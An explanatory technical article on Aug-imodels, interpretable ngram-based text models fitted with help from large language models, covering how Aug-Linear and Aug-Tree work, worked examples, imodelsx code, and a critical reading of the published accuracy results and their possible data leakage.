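# Aug-imodels: transparent text models built with the help of large language models

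## What Aug-imodels are for and the models they start from

Augmented interpretable models, or Aug-imodels, are text models simple enough for a person to read in full. They use a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text, only during fitting, when a computer sets the simple model's contents from labelled examples. The finished model makes predictions without the LLM. Singh, Askari and colleagues introduced the method in *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (Nature Communications, 2023).

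Such a model might appeal to people who need to label texts and care how each label was chosen. A bank may sort sentences from the financial news into good and bad, and have to explain the results to a regulator. A hospital may want to flag certain patient notes, and its doctors will want to know what triggered each flag. A neuroscientist who predicts brain activity from the words a person hears cares more about the reasons behind the predictions than the predictions themselves.

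An LLM would probably give the most accurate labels. But it calculates each label using millions or billions of parameters, the numbers set during training, and nobody can follow that calculation by looking at it, which is why such models are usually called black boxes. They also use a lot of energy and run badly on small devices. Older methods that count words need very little computation and are fully transparent, but they are often considerably less accurate on language tasks. Singh and colleagues try to narrow that gap by making transparent models more accurate.

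### Two readable models

The two models that Aug-imodels start from both treat a text as a collection of ngrams. An ngram is a run of n consecutive words. For example, "not" is a unigram, "not bad" is a bigram, and "not very amusing" is a trigram. A bag of ngrams records which ngrams occur in a text, but not where they occur.

A linear model gives every ngram a number, its coefficient, and adds up the coefficients of the ngrams in the text:

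g(E[y]) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Here each of x₁ to xₚ is 1 if its ngram occurs and 0 if it doesn't (or is a count of the ngram), the βs are the coefficients, and E[y] is the expected label. For a yes-or-no label, E[y] is the probability of "yes" and g is the logit, the logarithm of the odds, so a total of s gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

For example, a film-review model might have coefficients of −0.8 for "not", −1.5 for "bad" and zero for everything else. The review "not bad" would then total −2.3, which gives it a 9% probability of being positive. That is clearly too low. Adding the bigram "not bad" with a coefficient of +3.0 would raise the total to +0.7, or 67%. Anyone can redo this sum by hand and change a coefficient they disagree with.

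A decision tree replaces the sum with a sequence of yes-or-no checks, called splits. For example, a split might send a review left if it contains "dull" and right if it doesn't, and the review then meets another check. The path ends at a leaf, and the prediction is the average label of the training texts that ended at the same leaf. CART, the standard procedure from 1984, grows a tree one split at a time, each time picking the check that best separates the labels. For classification, it measures the mixture of labels by Gini impurity, the chance that two texts drawn at random from a group have different labels. A set of 100 reviews, half of them positive, has an impurity of 0.5. If 20 of them contain "dull" and 18 of those are negative, the impurity is 0.18 in that group and 0.48 among the other 80. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.42. The split therefore lowers the impurity by 0.08,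 and CART compares this reduction with that of every other ngram.

### Where ngrams run out of data

Longer ngrams such as "not bad" capture meaning that single words miss, but there are far too many of them. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000³, or 10¹², different trigrams. Real texts contain only a tiny fraction of these, and usually most of those appear rarely. Singh and colleagues trained on 2,313 sentences from the Financial Phrasebank, a collection of financial news sentences with sentiment labels. Those sentences contain 39,597 different trigrams, about 17 for every labeled sentence, and 91% of the trigrams occur exactly once. The share that occur once is 93% in Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film-review sentences, and 89% in a set of tweets with emotion labels. It is only 13% in SST2, a second film-review set, probably because many of its 67,349 training examples are overlapping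 fragments of the same sentences.

A trigram that occurs only once in the training texts gives a model one label to learn from. If "said on Tuesday" and "profit rose sharply" each appear once, in positive sentences, they look like equally good signs of a positive text. A model that treats such coincidences as patterns overfits, meaning that it does well on the training texts and worse on new ones. The usual remedy, a penalty on large coefficients, shrinks the coefficients of useful and useless phrases alike. New texts also contain trigrams that were not in the training set, and an ordinary ngram model generally gives all of these a coefficient of zero. So it is no surprise that the plain models' accuracy levelled off or fell when Singh and colleagues let them use longer ngrams.

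Trees have a similar problem. A CART split checks for one ngram, so a tree that splits on "dull" needs further splits for "dreary" and "lackluster", each based on fewer training texts. In both models, two phrases with the same meaning are separate entries in a list.

### What the language model supplies

An LLM can turn a text into an embedding, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. Embeddings of single words are older than LLMs, but they don't capture how the meanings of words combine. An LLM can embed a phrase like "not bad" as a unit.

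Singh and colleagues get most of their embeddings from BERT, a model that Google researchers published in 2018 and trained to fill in words blanked out of ordinary text. With about 110 million parameters, BERT is very small by current standards, but Singh and colleagues count it as an LLM. They also rely on finetuning, which means further training an existing LLM on labelled examples of one task. Finetuning BERT on film reviews adds information about the labels to its embeddings, so that they reflect what distinguishes praise from complaint.

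Aug-Linear, the additive kind of Aug-imodel, computes each ngram's coefficient from the LLM's embedding of it, so similar phrases get similar coefficients, even phrases absent from the training texts. Aug-Tree, the tree version, uses an LLM to suggest related phrases to add to each split. Both meet the definition of Singh and colleagues, in which the method uses an LLM to fit an interpretable model but "does not use the LLM during inference", that is, when making predictions. The fitted model is a dictionary of ngrams with a coefficient for each, or a tree of phrase checks.

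This makes the calculation transparent, but not its origins. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) takes up the philosopher Anders Søgaard's distinction between two kinds of opacity. A model has inference opacity if experts cannot tell why a given input leads to a given output, and training opacity if they cannot tell how the training data led to the model's parameters. An Aug-imodel has no inference opacity, but it still has a good deal of training opacity, because nobody can trace why BERT's embedding of some phrase led to one coefficient and not another. An auditor can spot and correct a strange coefficient, but may never learn where it came from.

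### Exact models and explained models

The main alternative is to keep the opaque model and produce an approximate account of its answer afterwards, a post hoc explanation. The best-known method for this is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (this Singh is Sameer, not Chandan, the first author of the Aug-imodels article). To explain one label, LIME makes many copies of the text with words removed at random and runs the opaque model on each copy. It then looks for a small linear model g that keeps this sum low:

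Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z runs over the copies, f(z) is the opaque model's output, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. The small model can use only a few words, and their scores are the explanation. SHAP, another common method, divides the difference between this prediction and the average prediction among the words, using a rule from game theory for sharing joint winnings.

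Whenever a transparent model is possible, Singh and colleagues prefer it to explaining an opaque model with LIME or SHAP. An appendix to their preprint, *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (2022, revised 2023), gives three reasons. LIME and SHAP scores are approximations. They change from text to text, so checking them once isn't enough. They are also scores for single words, so the effect of a phrase like "not very good" has to be divided among its three words. Aug-Linear has a separate coefficient for "not very good" and for each shorter phrase inside it, and these coefficients are the same in every text.

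Ribeiro and colleagues had already pointed out that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand it, even if every weight is visible. A 20-word sentence contains 57 ngrams of up to three words, which is manageable, but a hospital record of several pages contains thousands. For a record that long, the model is transparent only in the sense that someone could check how the weights add up.

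*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the general argument against post hoc explanation. Rudin reasons that a perfectly faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model and could replace it, so any explanation needed alongside the model must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user cannot tell which. Even when the two agree, the explanation may rely on different features from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear approximation of COMPAS that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, and a model that used only those two features could have produced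 similar scores.

Rudin also holds that the supposed loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model is often a myth. This claim applies less well to text. Rudin makes it chiefly for structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns, whereas Singh and colleagues acknowledge a considerable gap in language tasks, which Aug-Linear does not fully close. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) also notes that building an interpretable model that matches an opaque one takes substantial subject knowledge. An Aug-imodel gets some of that knowledge with little labour, since the LLM supplies information about which phrases belong together.

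Post hoc explanations have revealed real faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the prediction for one post was based on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The high accuracy came from quirks of the message headers. However, a linear model on the same words would very likely have shown the fault in its coefficients, without a separate explanation method.

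Hatherley and colleagues give the most careful defence. They accept that post hoc explanations do not reproduce what the opaque model computes, but answer that people rely on human experts, whose explanations do not reproduce the workings of their brains either. They judge an explanation by whether it helps its user. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists who saw the influential regions of a chest X-ray highlighted were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who had only the opaque model's output. They also report contrary results, including a study in which explanations made the joint performance of people and AI worse. The X-ray experiment compared an opaque model with and without explanations, so it does not show whether a transparent model would have served a hospital better.

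Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, come closer to that comparison, though on tabular data rather than text. They score models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Their opaque models averaged 0.917 and a transparent additive model 0.900. A predictor they built only from SHAP explanations reached 0.895. On this evidence they lean towards opaque models with explanations, since the user keeps the extra accuracy and the explanations convey nearly as much as the transparent model would. But they also attribute the remaining gap to interactions between features, which no additive explanation can convey, so the explanations leave out the part of the model that provides the extra accuracy.

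That is a serious defect for a bank or hospital that must state exactly why a text got its label, and Rudin's argument holds in such cases. Where the only aim is better decisions, experiments can justify using explanations by showing that decisions improve.

Neuroscientists, by contrast, use the model only as a means of learning about the brain. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that approximate explanations can still advance science if researchers treat them as hypotheses and test them. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) adds that neither reliable predictions nor a faithful explanation of the model is enough to show that the phenomenon works the same way. This limit also applies to transparent models. Their coefficients describe the model exactly, but further experiments are needed to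 determine whether they also describe a brain.

### From Emb-GAM to Aug-Linear

Chandan Singh researches interpretable machine learning at Microsoft Research. In 2021 Singh, Bin Yu and three other colleagues published imodels, a Python package for fitting interpretable models. The name Aug-imodels refers to that package, because Aug-imodels are the same sort of model augmented with an LLM.

The method first appeared in September 2022 as *Emb-GAM*, in a preprint by Singh and Jianfeng Gao, also of Microsoft Research. The preprint covered only the additive model. "Emb" stands for embedding and "GAM" for generalized additive model, which extends the linear model so that each feature can contribute through its own curve. By April 2023 the preprint had a new title and two more authors, Armin Askari of the University of California, Berkeley, and Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research, who had earlier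 used additive models to predict the risk of death from pneumonia. This version introduced the general idea of an Aug-imodel, added Aug-Tree and called the additive model Aug-GAM. The journal version of 30 November 2023 renamed it Aug-Linear, which fits the mathematics better because each ngram contributes a single coefficient rather than a curve. Readers looking for the code or early citations will find all three names.

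## How to fit Aug-Linear and Aug-Tree

A user needs labelled texts to fit either model. Aug-Linear also requires an LLM that produces embeddings and an ordinary logistic regression program, while Aug-Tree requires an LLM that can write lists of phrases.

### Aug-Linear in four steps

The first step is to split every training text into ngrams. Singh and colleagues use the tokenizer from spaCy, a language-processing library, to split text into words and punctuation marks. LLM tokenizers, by contrast, often break rare words into fragments, and a coefficient for a fragment would mean little to a reader.

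In the second step, the LLM embeds each ngram on its own. BERT splits the ngram into tokens, adds a marker token at each end, and returns 768 numbers for every token. Averaging over the tokens gives the embedding φ(xᵢ), a single list of 768 numbers. Each ngram needs only one embedding, however many texts contain it. A model that uses single words, bigrams and trigrams still needs about 75,000 embeddings for the Financial Phrasebank.

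The third step adds up the embeddings of all the ngrams in a text, so a text of any length becomes one list of 768 numbers. The fourth step fits a linear model to these sums:

g(E[y]) = β + wᵀ Σᵢ φ(xᵢ)

Here β is a constant and w is a list of 768 weights. The product wᵀφ multiplies each number in an embedding by the matching weight and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no label, g is again the logit. The fitting program looks for the β and w that minimise

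−Σⱼ [yⱼ log pⱼ + (1 − yⱼ) log(1 − pⱼ)] + λ‖w‖²

where yⱼ is the label of training text j (1 or 0) and pⱼ is the model's probability that the label is 1. The first part, the cross-entropy, is large when the model gives the correct labels low probabilities. The second part is a penalty on the squares of the weights, and λ sets its strength. Singh and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation: they fit the model on part of the training data, check it on the rest, repeat this with other divisions of the data, and keep the value that does best. They choose the length of the ngrams in the same way.

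With more than two classes, each class has its own weights, so every ngram has one coefficient per class. If the label is a quantity, such as the activity of a brain region, the model outputs the total directly and is trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy.

### Why the result is still a list of phrase scores

Multiplying w by a sum of embeddings gives the same result as multiplying w by each embedding and then adding:

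wᵀ Σᵢ φ(xᵢ) = Σᵢ wᵀφ(xᵢ)

Each ngram therefore adds a fixed coefficient, wᵀφ(xᵢ), to the total. Aug-Linear differs from an ordinary linear model only in how it obtains these coefficients.

This works only because the LLM embeds each ngram separately. The more common method is to embed the whole text and fit a linear model to the result, but then the numbers BERT computes for "bad" depend on all the other words in the review, so "bad" has no fixed effect. Embedding each ngram separately fixes its effect but ignores all context outside the ngram. In "not, in my view, a bad film", no trigram contains both "not" and "bad", so Aug-Linear scores them independently.

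The number of weights in Aug-Linear depends on the LLM, not on the vocabulary. A plain linear model on the Financial Phrasebank's words, bigrams and trigrams has about 75,000 coefficients to fit from 2,313 sentences, while Aug-Linear has 768 weights and a constant. Aug-Linear therefore cannot fit the coefficient of a phrase that occurs only once without changing w, which also changes the coefficients of other phrases. The fit gets worse if those coefficients no longer match the labels of the sentences they appear in.

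A standard inequality shows how closely the coefficients of two phrases a and b must agree:

|wᵀφ(a) − wᵀφ(b)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖φ(a) − φ(b)‖

The coefficients of two phrases differ by at most the distance between their embeddings multiplied by the length of w, and the penalty keeps w short. This helps when the LLM places "profit rose" near "earnings increased", but hurts when it places "profit rose" near "profit fell", which may well happen because the two phrases occur in similar sentences. Finetuning the LLM on the task first tends to move such pairs apart, and in the experiments of Singh and colleagues, a finetuned BERT gave better accuracy than the original BERT on all four text datasets.

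### The dictionary of coefficients

Once w is known, the user computes the coefficient wᵀφ(xᵢ) for every ngram in the training texts, saves the coefficients in a dictionary together with β, and can delete the LLM. To label a new text, a program splits it into ngrams, looks up their coefficients and adds them to β. The program has to split the text exactly as in training. For example, spaCy divides "don't" into "do" and "n't", so a program that split only at spaces would look up "don't" and find no coefficient.

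In this invented example, each embedding has two numbers instead of 768, w = (2, −1), β = 0, and the review is "not bad".

| Ngram | Embedding | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | (−0.2, 0.1) | 2 × (−0.2) − 1 × 0.1 | −0.5 |
| bad | (−0.6, 0.3) | 2 × (−0.6) − 1 × 0.3 | −1.5 |
| not bad | (1.1, −0.5) | 2 × 1.1 − 1 × (−0.5) | 2.7 |

The total is 0.7, so the probability that the review is positive is about 0.67. Adding the embeddings first gives (0.3, −0.1), and multiplying that by w gives 0.7 again.

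Every text that contains "not bad" also contains "not" and "bad", so the phrase's effect is the sum of all three entries. An auditor who looked up only "not bad" would find 2.7 and overestimate the effect almost fourfold. In a model with trigrams, entries such as "was not bad" would also change the total. To weaken the phrase's effect, the auditor should lower the 2.7, because changing the entry for "not" would affect every text containing "not".

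The example works only because the invented embedding of "not bad" is far from the sum of its words' embeddings. If it were equal to that sum, (−0.8, 0.4), its coefficient would be −2.0. The total would fall to −4.0 and the probability to 2%, a worse result than using no bigrams. Singh and colleagues tested for this problem on the film-review set SST2. They fitted two plain models, one on single words and one on bigrams, and picked the ten bigrams whose coefficients were furthest from the sum of their words' coefficients. Aug-Linear's coefficients for these bigrams also differed from the sums, and in directions that made intuitive sense. This is encouraging, but ten bigrams from one dataset are a small sample. Anyone fitting a model for another subject can easily repeat the check.

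New texts will contain ngrams that are not in the dictionary. The LLM can embed such an ngram, and w then gives it a coefficient, but this requires running the LLM during prediction, which gives up the main benefit of the method. The auditor can also no longer read every coefficient in advance. The model can instead count missing ngrams as zero. As a compromise, its builder can collect phrases from unlabelled texts of the same kind before deployment, compute their coefficients and add them to the dictionary. This requires no labels. Singh and colleagues similarly used a model fitted on words and bigrams to score trigrams.

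### Aug-Tree, one split at a time

Aug-Tree grows a tree in the same order as CART and uses the same objective, but a single split can check for any of several ngrams, such as "bad", "dull" or "poor". A text goes down one branch if it contains at least one of them and down the other if it doesn't.

Each split in Aug-Tree begins with the single ngram that CART would choose. Singh and colleagues then send GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) the prompt "Generate 100 concise phrases that are very similar to the keyphrase:", followed by the ngram and the start of a numbered list. A program separates the answer into phrases and removes duplicates. The method then tries each phrase in the split and rejects it if it makes the separation of the labels worse. The remaining phrases, called expansions, join the original ngram in the split. The procedure repeats on the two groups of texts that the split produces,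 until the tree reaches its maximum depth.

The prompt contains no training texts or labels, so a hospital that uses an outside company's LLM would send it short phrases, not patient notes. But the LLM also gets no information about the task, and only the screening step adapts its suggestions to the data.

OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 in January 2024, so nobody can reproduce the published trees exactly by rerunning the procedure. Any recent LLM can write a list of similar phrases, but it may format the list differently. The original prompt ends with "1." because text-davinci-003 continued the text in the prompt. A chat model may instead start with an introductory sentence that the program has to discard.

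### How the screen works

The screen uses Gini impurity, as CART does. If pₖ is the share of texts in a group with label k, the group's impurity is

G = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

A group with only one label has an impurity of 0. If a split divides n texts into groups of n₁ and n₂, it decreases the impurity by

G(all) − (n₁/n) · G(group 1) − (n₂/n) · G(group 2)

An invented example has five positive and five negative reviews. "Bad" occurs in two of the negative reviews, "dull" in two others, and "terrible" in one positive review ("I had a terrible cold but loved every minute"). CART starts with "bad", and the LLM suggests "dull" and then "terrible".

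| Phrases in the split | Reviews with any of them | Other reviews | Impurity decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 2 negative | 5 positive, 3 negative | 0.125 |
| bad, dull | 4 negative | 5 positive, 1 negative | 0.333 |
| bad, dull, terrible | 4 negative, 1 positive | 4 positive, 1 negative | 0.180 |

Adding "dull" makes the split much better, so it stays. Adding "terrible" reduces the decrease in impurity from 0.333 to 0.180, so a greedy screen, which compares each candidate with the best split so far, rejects it. The article's text describes this kind of screen, since it excludes any phrase that increases the split's impurity.

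The pseudocode in the preprint's appendix works differently. It calculates the impurity decrease for the original ngram, 0.125, and compares every later split with that figure without updating it. Since 0.180 is more than 0.125, "terrible" stays in. The result also depends on the order of the suggestions, because a good expansion early in the list can let bad ones in later. If "terrible" came before "dull", the split "bad, terrible" would have a decrease of only 0.024, and the screen would reject it.

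It is also unclear whether Aug-Tree keeps a phrase that occurs in none of the training texts. Adding "dreary" to the split above changes nothing, because none of the ten reviews contains it. Both the article's description and the pseudocode reject only phrases that make the split worse, so "dreary" should stay. Singh and colleagues also list the ability to capture relationships with ngrams absent from the training data as an advantage of Aug-Tree. But on average, only 0.8 of 83.3 different candidates passed the screen. Many of the candidates must have been missing from the texts at a given split, and far more would have passed if missing phrases were kept, so the program that produced the published trees probably dropped them.

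If the screen drops unseen phrases, the LLM only helps group phrases already in the training data, and it doesn't help the tree classify a new review that uses an unseen word such as "dreary". If the screen keeps them, the tree covers more new texts, but the only evidence for some of its phrases is that the LLM suggested them as similar. A user can check which of these a program does by searching the training texts for every phrase in a fitted tree. Running the ten-review example, with the two suggestions supplied by hand, would show whether the program updates its comparison value.

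Someone who writes their own version can settle both questions in a few lines:

```python
phrases = [first_ngram]
best = impurity_decrease(phrases)
for candidate in suggestions:
    new = impurity_decrease(phrases + [candidate])
    if new > best:
        phrases.append(candidate)
        best = new
```

This version accepts a phrase only if it improves the split, so it drops unseen phrases. Changing ">" to ">=" would keep them. Even with this check, the procedure never reconsiders an accepted phrase, and it tests every phrase on the same texts used to train the tree. Deep in a tree, where a split may have only a few dozen texts, a useless phrase can improve the split by chance.

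### Choices for the user

For Aug-Linear, the choice of embedding model probably deserves the most attention. Singh and colleagues mostly used versions of BERT that others had already finetuned on the same datasets and put online. A user with a new task may have to finetune a model first, which takes labelled texts and usually a graphics processor. If the finetuning includes test texts, their labels leak into the embeddings and the measured accuracy is too high, so these texts need to be kept out of both the finetuning and the linear fit.

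Longer ngrams capture more context, but they lengthen the dictionary and so require more embeddings. Singh and colleagues also tried using only noun phrases, which shortens the dictionary. Accuracy fell on all four datasets, perhaps because adjectives and verbs express so much of a text's sentiment. They also tried replacing the average over tokens with BERT's pooler output, which summarizes the whole input, but this made little difference.

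The main alternative to prompting in Aug-Tree is to find expansions with embeddings. The program embeds every ngram in the training texts and suggests those closest to the one being expanded. A small model such as BERT can do this on the user's own computer, but it has to process every ngram, whereas prompting takes one request per split. In tests by Singh and colleagues, trees built with embeddings separated the labels less well than trees built with prompts on all four datasets. This may be partly because embeddings tend to place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together.

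A prompt written for the particular dataset gave about the same results as the general one. Starting from five CART ngrams instead of one improved performance on the tweets but hurt it on the financial news. Stemming, which strips word endings so that "increased" and "increasing" count as the same word, reduced performance on the financial news almost to the level of guessing. None of these options was reliably better than the default.

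The number of LLM requests grows with the number of splits. A tree of depth 3 has at most 7 splits, and one of depth 8 has at most 255. Singh and colleagues also fitted groups of 40 trees of depth 8, each on a random resample of the data, and averaged their predictions. This takes at most 10,200 requests, but many trees will split on the same phrases, and saving the LLM's answers avoids repeating those requests. Few people would read 40 such trees, so this option loses much of the transparency that is the reason to use the method.

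### The imodelsx package

Both models are available in imodelsx, a Python package that complements the older imodels. It follows the conventions of scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning, so a user creates a model, calls `fit` on the training data and then calls `predict` on new texts. After installation with `pip install imodelsx`, a film-review model takes a few lines:

```python
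from imodelsx import AugLinearClassifier

# train_texts and new_texts are lists of strings,
# train_labels is a list of 0s and 1s
model = AugLinearClassifier(
    checkpoint="textattack/bert-base-uncased-SST-2",
    ngrams=2,
)
model.fit(train_texts, train_labels)
predictions = model.predict(new_texts)

scores = model.coefs_dict_
for phrase in sorted(scores, key=scores.get)[:20]:
    print(phrase, round(scores[phrase], 2))
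```

The `checkpoint` is the name of the embedding model, here a BERT finetuned on SST2 that the package downloads from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The setting `ngrams=2` selects bigrams. The last three lines print the 20 most negative entries in the dictionary. These entries are worth checking to see whether the dictionary includes single words as well as bigrams, since this affects how to read every coefficient.

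`AugTreeClassifier` is the corresponding class for trees, and `AugLinearRegressor` and `AugTreeRegressor` predict quantities instead of categories. Aug-Linear needs a model that runs on the user's own machine, because the package has to read the model's embeddings. Aug-Tree can use any LLM that generates text for its expansions, including those that OpenAI and Anthropic offer over the internet. The package stores the LLM's answers on disk and reuses them when a request is repeated. In 2024 the readme of imodelsx still gave text-davinci-003 as an example, months after OpenAI had withdrawn it, so older instructions may need updating.

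## How accurate, small and readable the fitted models are

Singh and colleagues tested Aug-Linear on financial news (Financial Phrasebank), two sets of film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes and SST2) and tweets labelled with emotions (Emotion). The table shows the percentage of test texts that each model labelled correctly. The last row shows the score from giving every text the most common label, based on the class shares in the 2022 version of *Emb-GAM*.

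| Model | Financial Phrasebank | Rotten Tomatoes | SST2 | Emotion | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug-Linear | 92.8 | 81.6 | 86.9 | 89.5 | 87.7 |
| Bag of ngrams | 85.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 | 89.0 | 83.0 |
| TF-IDF | 84.9 | 75.9 | 83.4 | 89.2 | 83.4 |
| GloVe | 80.5 | 78.7 | 80.1 | 73.1 | 78.1 |
| Finetuned BERT | 98.0 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 93.6 | 92.9 |
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 39.6 | 82.7 | 90.5 | 45.1 | 64.5 |
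| GPT-J, zero-shot | 27.0 | 58.9 | 58.4 | 19.3 | 40.9 |
| Commonest label | 62 | 50 | 56 | 34 | 50.5 |

TF-IDF is a bag of ngrams that gives less weight to ngrams found in many texts. GloVe is a set of single-word embeddings from 2014. Finetuned BERT processes the whole text at once, so it can use context that Aug-Linear doesn't use.

On average, Aug-Linear closes nearly half of the accuracy gap between a bag of ngrams and finetuned BERT, but remains four to six percentage points behind BERT. On Financial Phrasebank, it mislabels 7.2% of sentences, about 3.6 times BERT's 2.0%. On the other three datasets, it makes 1.5 to 1.7 times as many errors as BERT.

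Aug-Linear's gain over a bag of ngrams ranges from 7.8 points on Financial Phrasebank to 0.5 on Emotion, which is ten tweets out of 2,000. Singh and colleagues give a margin of ±0.03 for Aug-Linear's score on Emotion, which covers only the variation between three random splits of the fitting data. The choice of test tweets adds a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the two models are practically tied on Emotion. Singh and colleagues suggest that word combinations matter less in this dataset.

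The journal article also says that Aug-Linear ran only on two-class tasks, with just the negative and positive sentences from Financial Phrasebank and just sadness and joy from Emotion, but this was probably meant to describe Aug-Tree. A note in the 2023 revision of *Emb-GAM* says that Aug-Tree's scores on these two datasets are not comparable with the main accuracy table because the tasks were changed to two classes. Aug-Linear's scores are also identical to those in the 2022 version, which lists three classes for Financial Phrasebank and six for Emotion. Its 89.5% on Emotion is therefore almost certainly for all six emotions.

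### The comparison with GPT-J and GPT-3

The journal article's abstract correctly states that Aug-Linear can outperform GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, but GPT-J is a weak baseline here. Aug-Linear was trained on at least 2,313 labelled texts per dataset, while GPT-J was used zero-shot, with only a prompt. GPT-J did much worse than always guessing the most common label on Financial Phrasebank and Emotion, and only two points better on SST2.

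Singh and colleagues averaged the accuracy over three human-written prompts from PromptSource, a public collection. For the sentiment tasks, the GPT model ranked the possible labels as continuations of the prompt. This average includes prompts that hardly work, whereas a user would try a few and keep the best.

The 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, given no labelled examples, scored higher than Aug-Linear on both film-review datasets, though its lead on Rotten Tomatoes was well within the variation between prompts. On Financial Phrasebank, GPT-3 was less accurate than always guessing the most common label. The results date from 2022 and 2023, and LLMs have improved a lot since then, so these scores don't show how Aug-Linear compares with a current LLM. The fairest comparison in the table is with finetuned BERT, which also learned from labelled texts and beats Aug-Linear on all four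 datasets.

### The role of finetuned embeddings

Most of Aug-Linear's advantage depends on embeddings from a BERT that somebody has already finetuned on the same task. The 2022 and 2023 versions of *Emb-GAM* report Aug-Linear's accuracy with several other embedding models:

| Source of embeddings | Financial Phrasebank | Rotten Tomatoes | SST2 | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, finetuned | 92.8 | 81.6 | 86.9 | 89.5 |
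| BERT, finetuned, single words only | 86.4 | 76.8 | 81.7 | 87.2 |
| BERT, not finetuned | 84.1 | 78.1 | 82.8 | 67.1 |
| Instructor, not finetuned | 76.1 | 80.0 | 84.7 | 71.0 |
| RoBERTa, finetuned | 77.8 | 83.6 | 89.1 | 88.5 |
| DistilBERT, listed as finetuned | 85.8 | 78.5 | 81.7 | 68.8 |
| DistilBERT, listed as not finetuned | 81.7 | 79.8 | 86.8 | 87.5 |

With the original BERT, Aug-Linear beats a bag of ngrams only on Rotten Tomatoes. It ties on SST2 and does 22 points worse on Emotion. The 2022 version of *Emb-GAM* reported that performance did not improve without a finetuned LLM. The journal article says only that embeddings from finetuned and larger models tend to work better.

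Aug-Linear beats a bag of ngrams only when it uses both finetuned embeddings and longer phrases. With finetuned embeddings of single words only, its average accuracy is 83.0%, the same as a bag of ngrams. Longer phrases probably help because finetuning teaches BERT how "not" or "very" changes the sentiment of the words around it.

Using a larger model without finetuning gave mixed results. Singh and colleagues tested Instructor, an embedding model that accepts a description of the task along with the text, and gave it a description for each dataset. It beat a bag of ngrams on both film-review sets, but lost by 9 points on Financial Phrasebank and 18 on Emotion. They also tried embeddings from GPT-2 and LLaMA for the journal version. Embedding models have improved since then, so a recent one is still worth comparing with a bag of ngrams when finetuning isn't possible.

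The DistilBERT rows seem to contradict this. DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, and according to the table, finetuning it lowered accuracy on three datasets, by almost 19 points on Emotion. The most likely explanation is that the two rows' labels are swapped. On Emotion, the 68.8% listed for DistilBERT with finetuning is close to BERT's result without it, and the 87.5% listed without finetuning is close to BERT's result with it. Microsoft's *distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english* gives the DistilBERT finetuned for SST2 an accuracy of 91.3% on whole texts, only slightly below BERT's 92.7%, so its embeddings should be useful. If the labels are swapped, finetuning lowered accuracy only on Financial Phrasebank, where the DistilBERT used had been finetuned for a different task, extracting relations from financial text.

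Finetuned RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, gave the best results on the film reviews and the second-worst on Financial Phrasebank. So a user should compare a few embedding models on their own data, even if all are finetuned.

The score of 92.8% on Financial Phrasebank may also be too high. The embeddings came from FinancialBERT, a version of BERT trained on financial text. According to Hugging Face's *FinancialBERT for Sentiment Analysis*, its developer finetuned it on Financial Phrasebank, which has 4,840 sentences, and tested it on 485 of them. Singh and colleagues tested Aug-Linear on 1,140 sentences from the same collection. At least 655 of those must have been outside FinancialBERT's test set, and so probably in its training data. If both test sets were chosen at random, about 90% of the 1,140 were outside it. The embeddings may therefore contain information about the labels that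 Aug-Linear had to predict.

It is hard to tell how much this matters. FinancialBERT scored about 98% on its own test sentences and 98.0% in the test by Singh and colleagues, so memorizing sentences doesn't seem to have helped it much. The comparison with a bag of ngrams is still unfair, because the bag of ngrams was trained on 2,313 labelled sentences and FinancialBERT on up to 4,355. A fairer comparison would finetune BERT on the 2,313 sentences alone.

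New users can easily miss this dependence. The example in the imodelsx readme, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, fits Aug-Linear on just 300 Rotten Tomatoes reviews, but it takes its embeddings from a DistilBERT already finetuned on Rotten Tomatoes. Someone with 300 labelled texts on a new subject should not expect similar accuracy. Anyone who finetunes a BERT for Aug-Linear already has a more accurate classifier in the BERT itself, so the reason to go on and fit Aug-Linear is to get a model that people can read or that runs on a small device.

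### Size and speed

Singh and colleagues put the reduction in size at roughly 1,000 times for a trigram model, compared with BERT's 110 million parameters. Their counts of distinct ngrams make it possible to check this:

| Dataset | Trigrams only | All ngrams up to trigrams | All ngrams, one coefficient per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Phrasebank | 2,778× | 1,462× | 487× |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 746× | 426× | 426× |
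| SST2 | 1,011× | 564× | 564× |
| Emotion | 546× | 341× | 57× |

The claim is about right if the dictionary contains only trigrams. A dictionary that also has single words and bigrams is usually 300 to 600 times smaller than BERT. When the model classifies text into six emotions, each ngram needs six coefficients, so the dictionary is only 57 times smaller.

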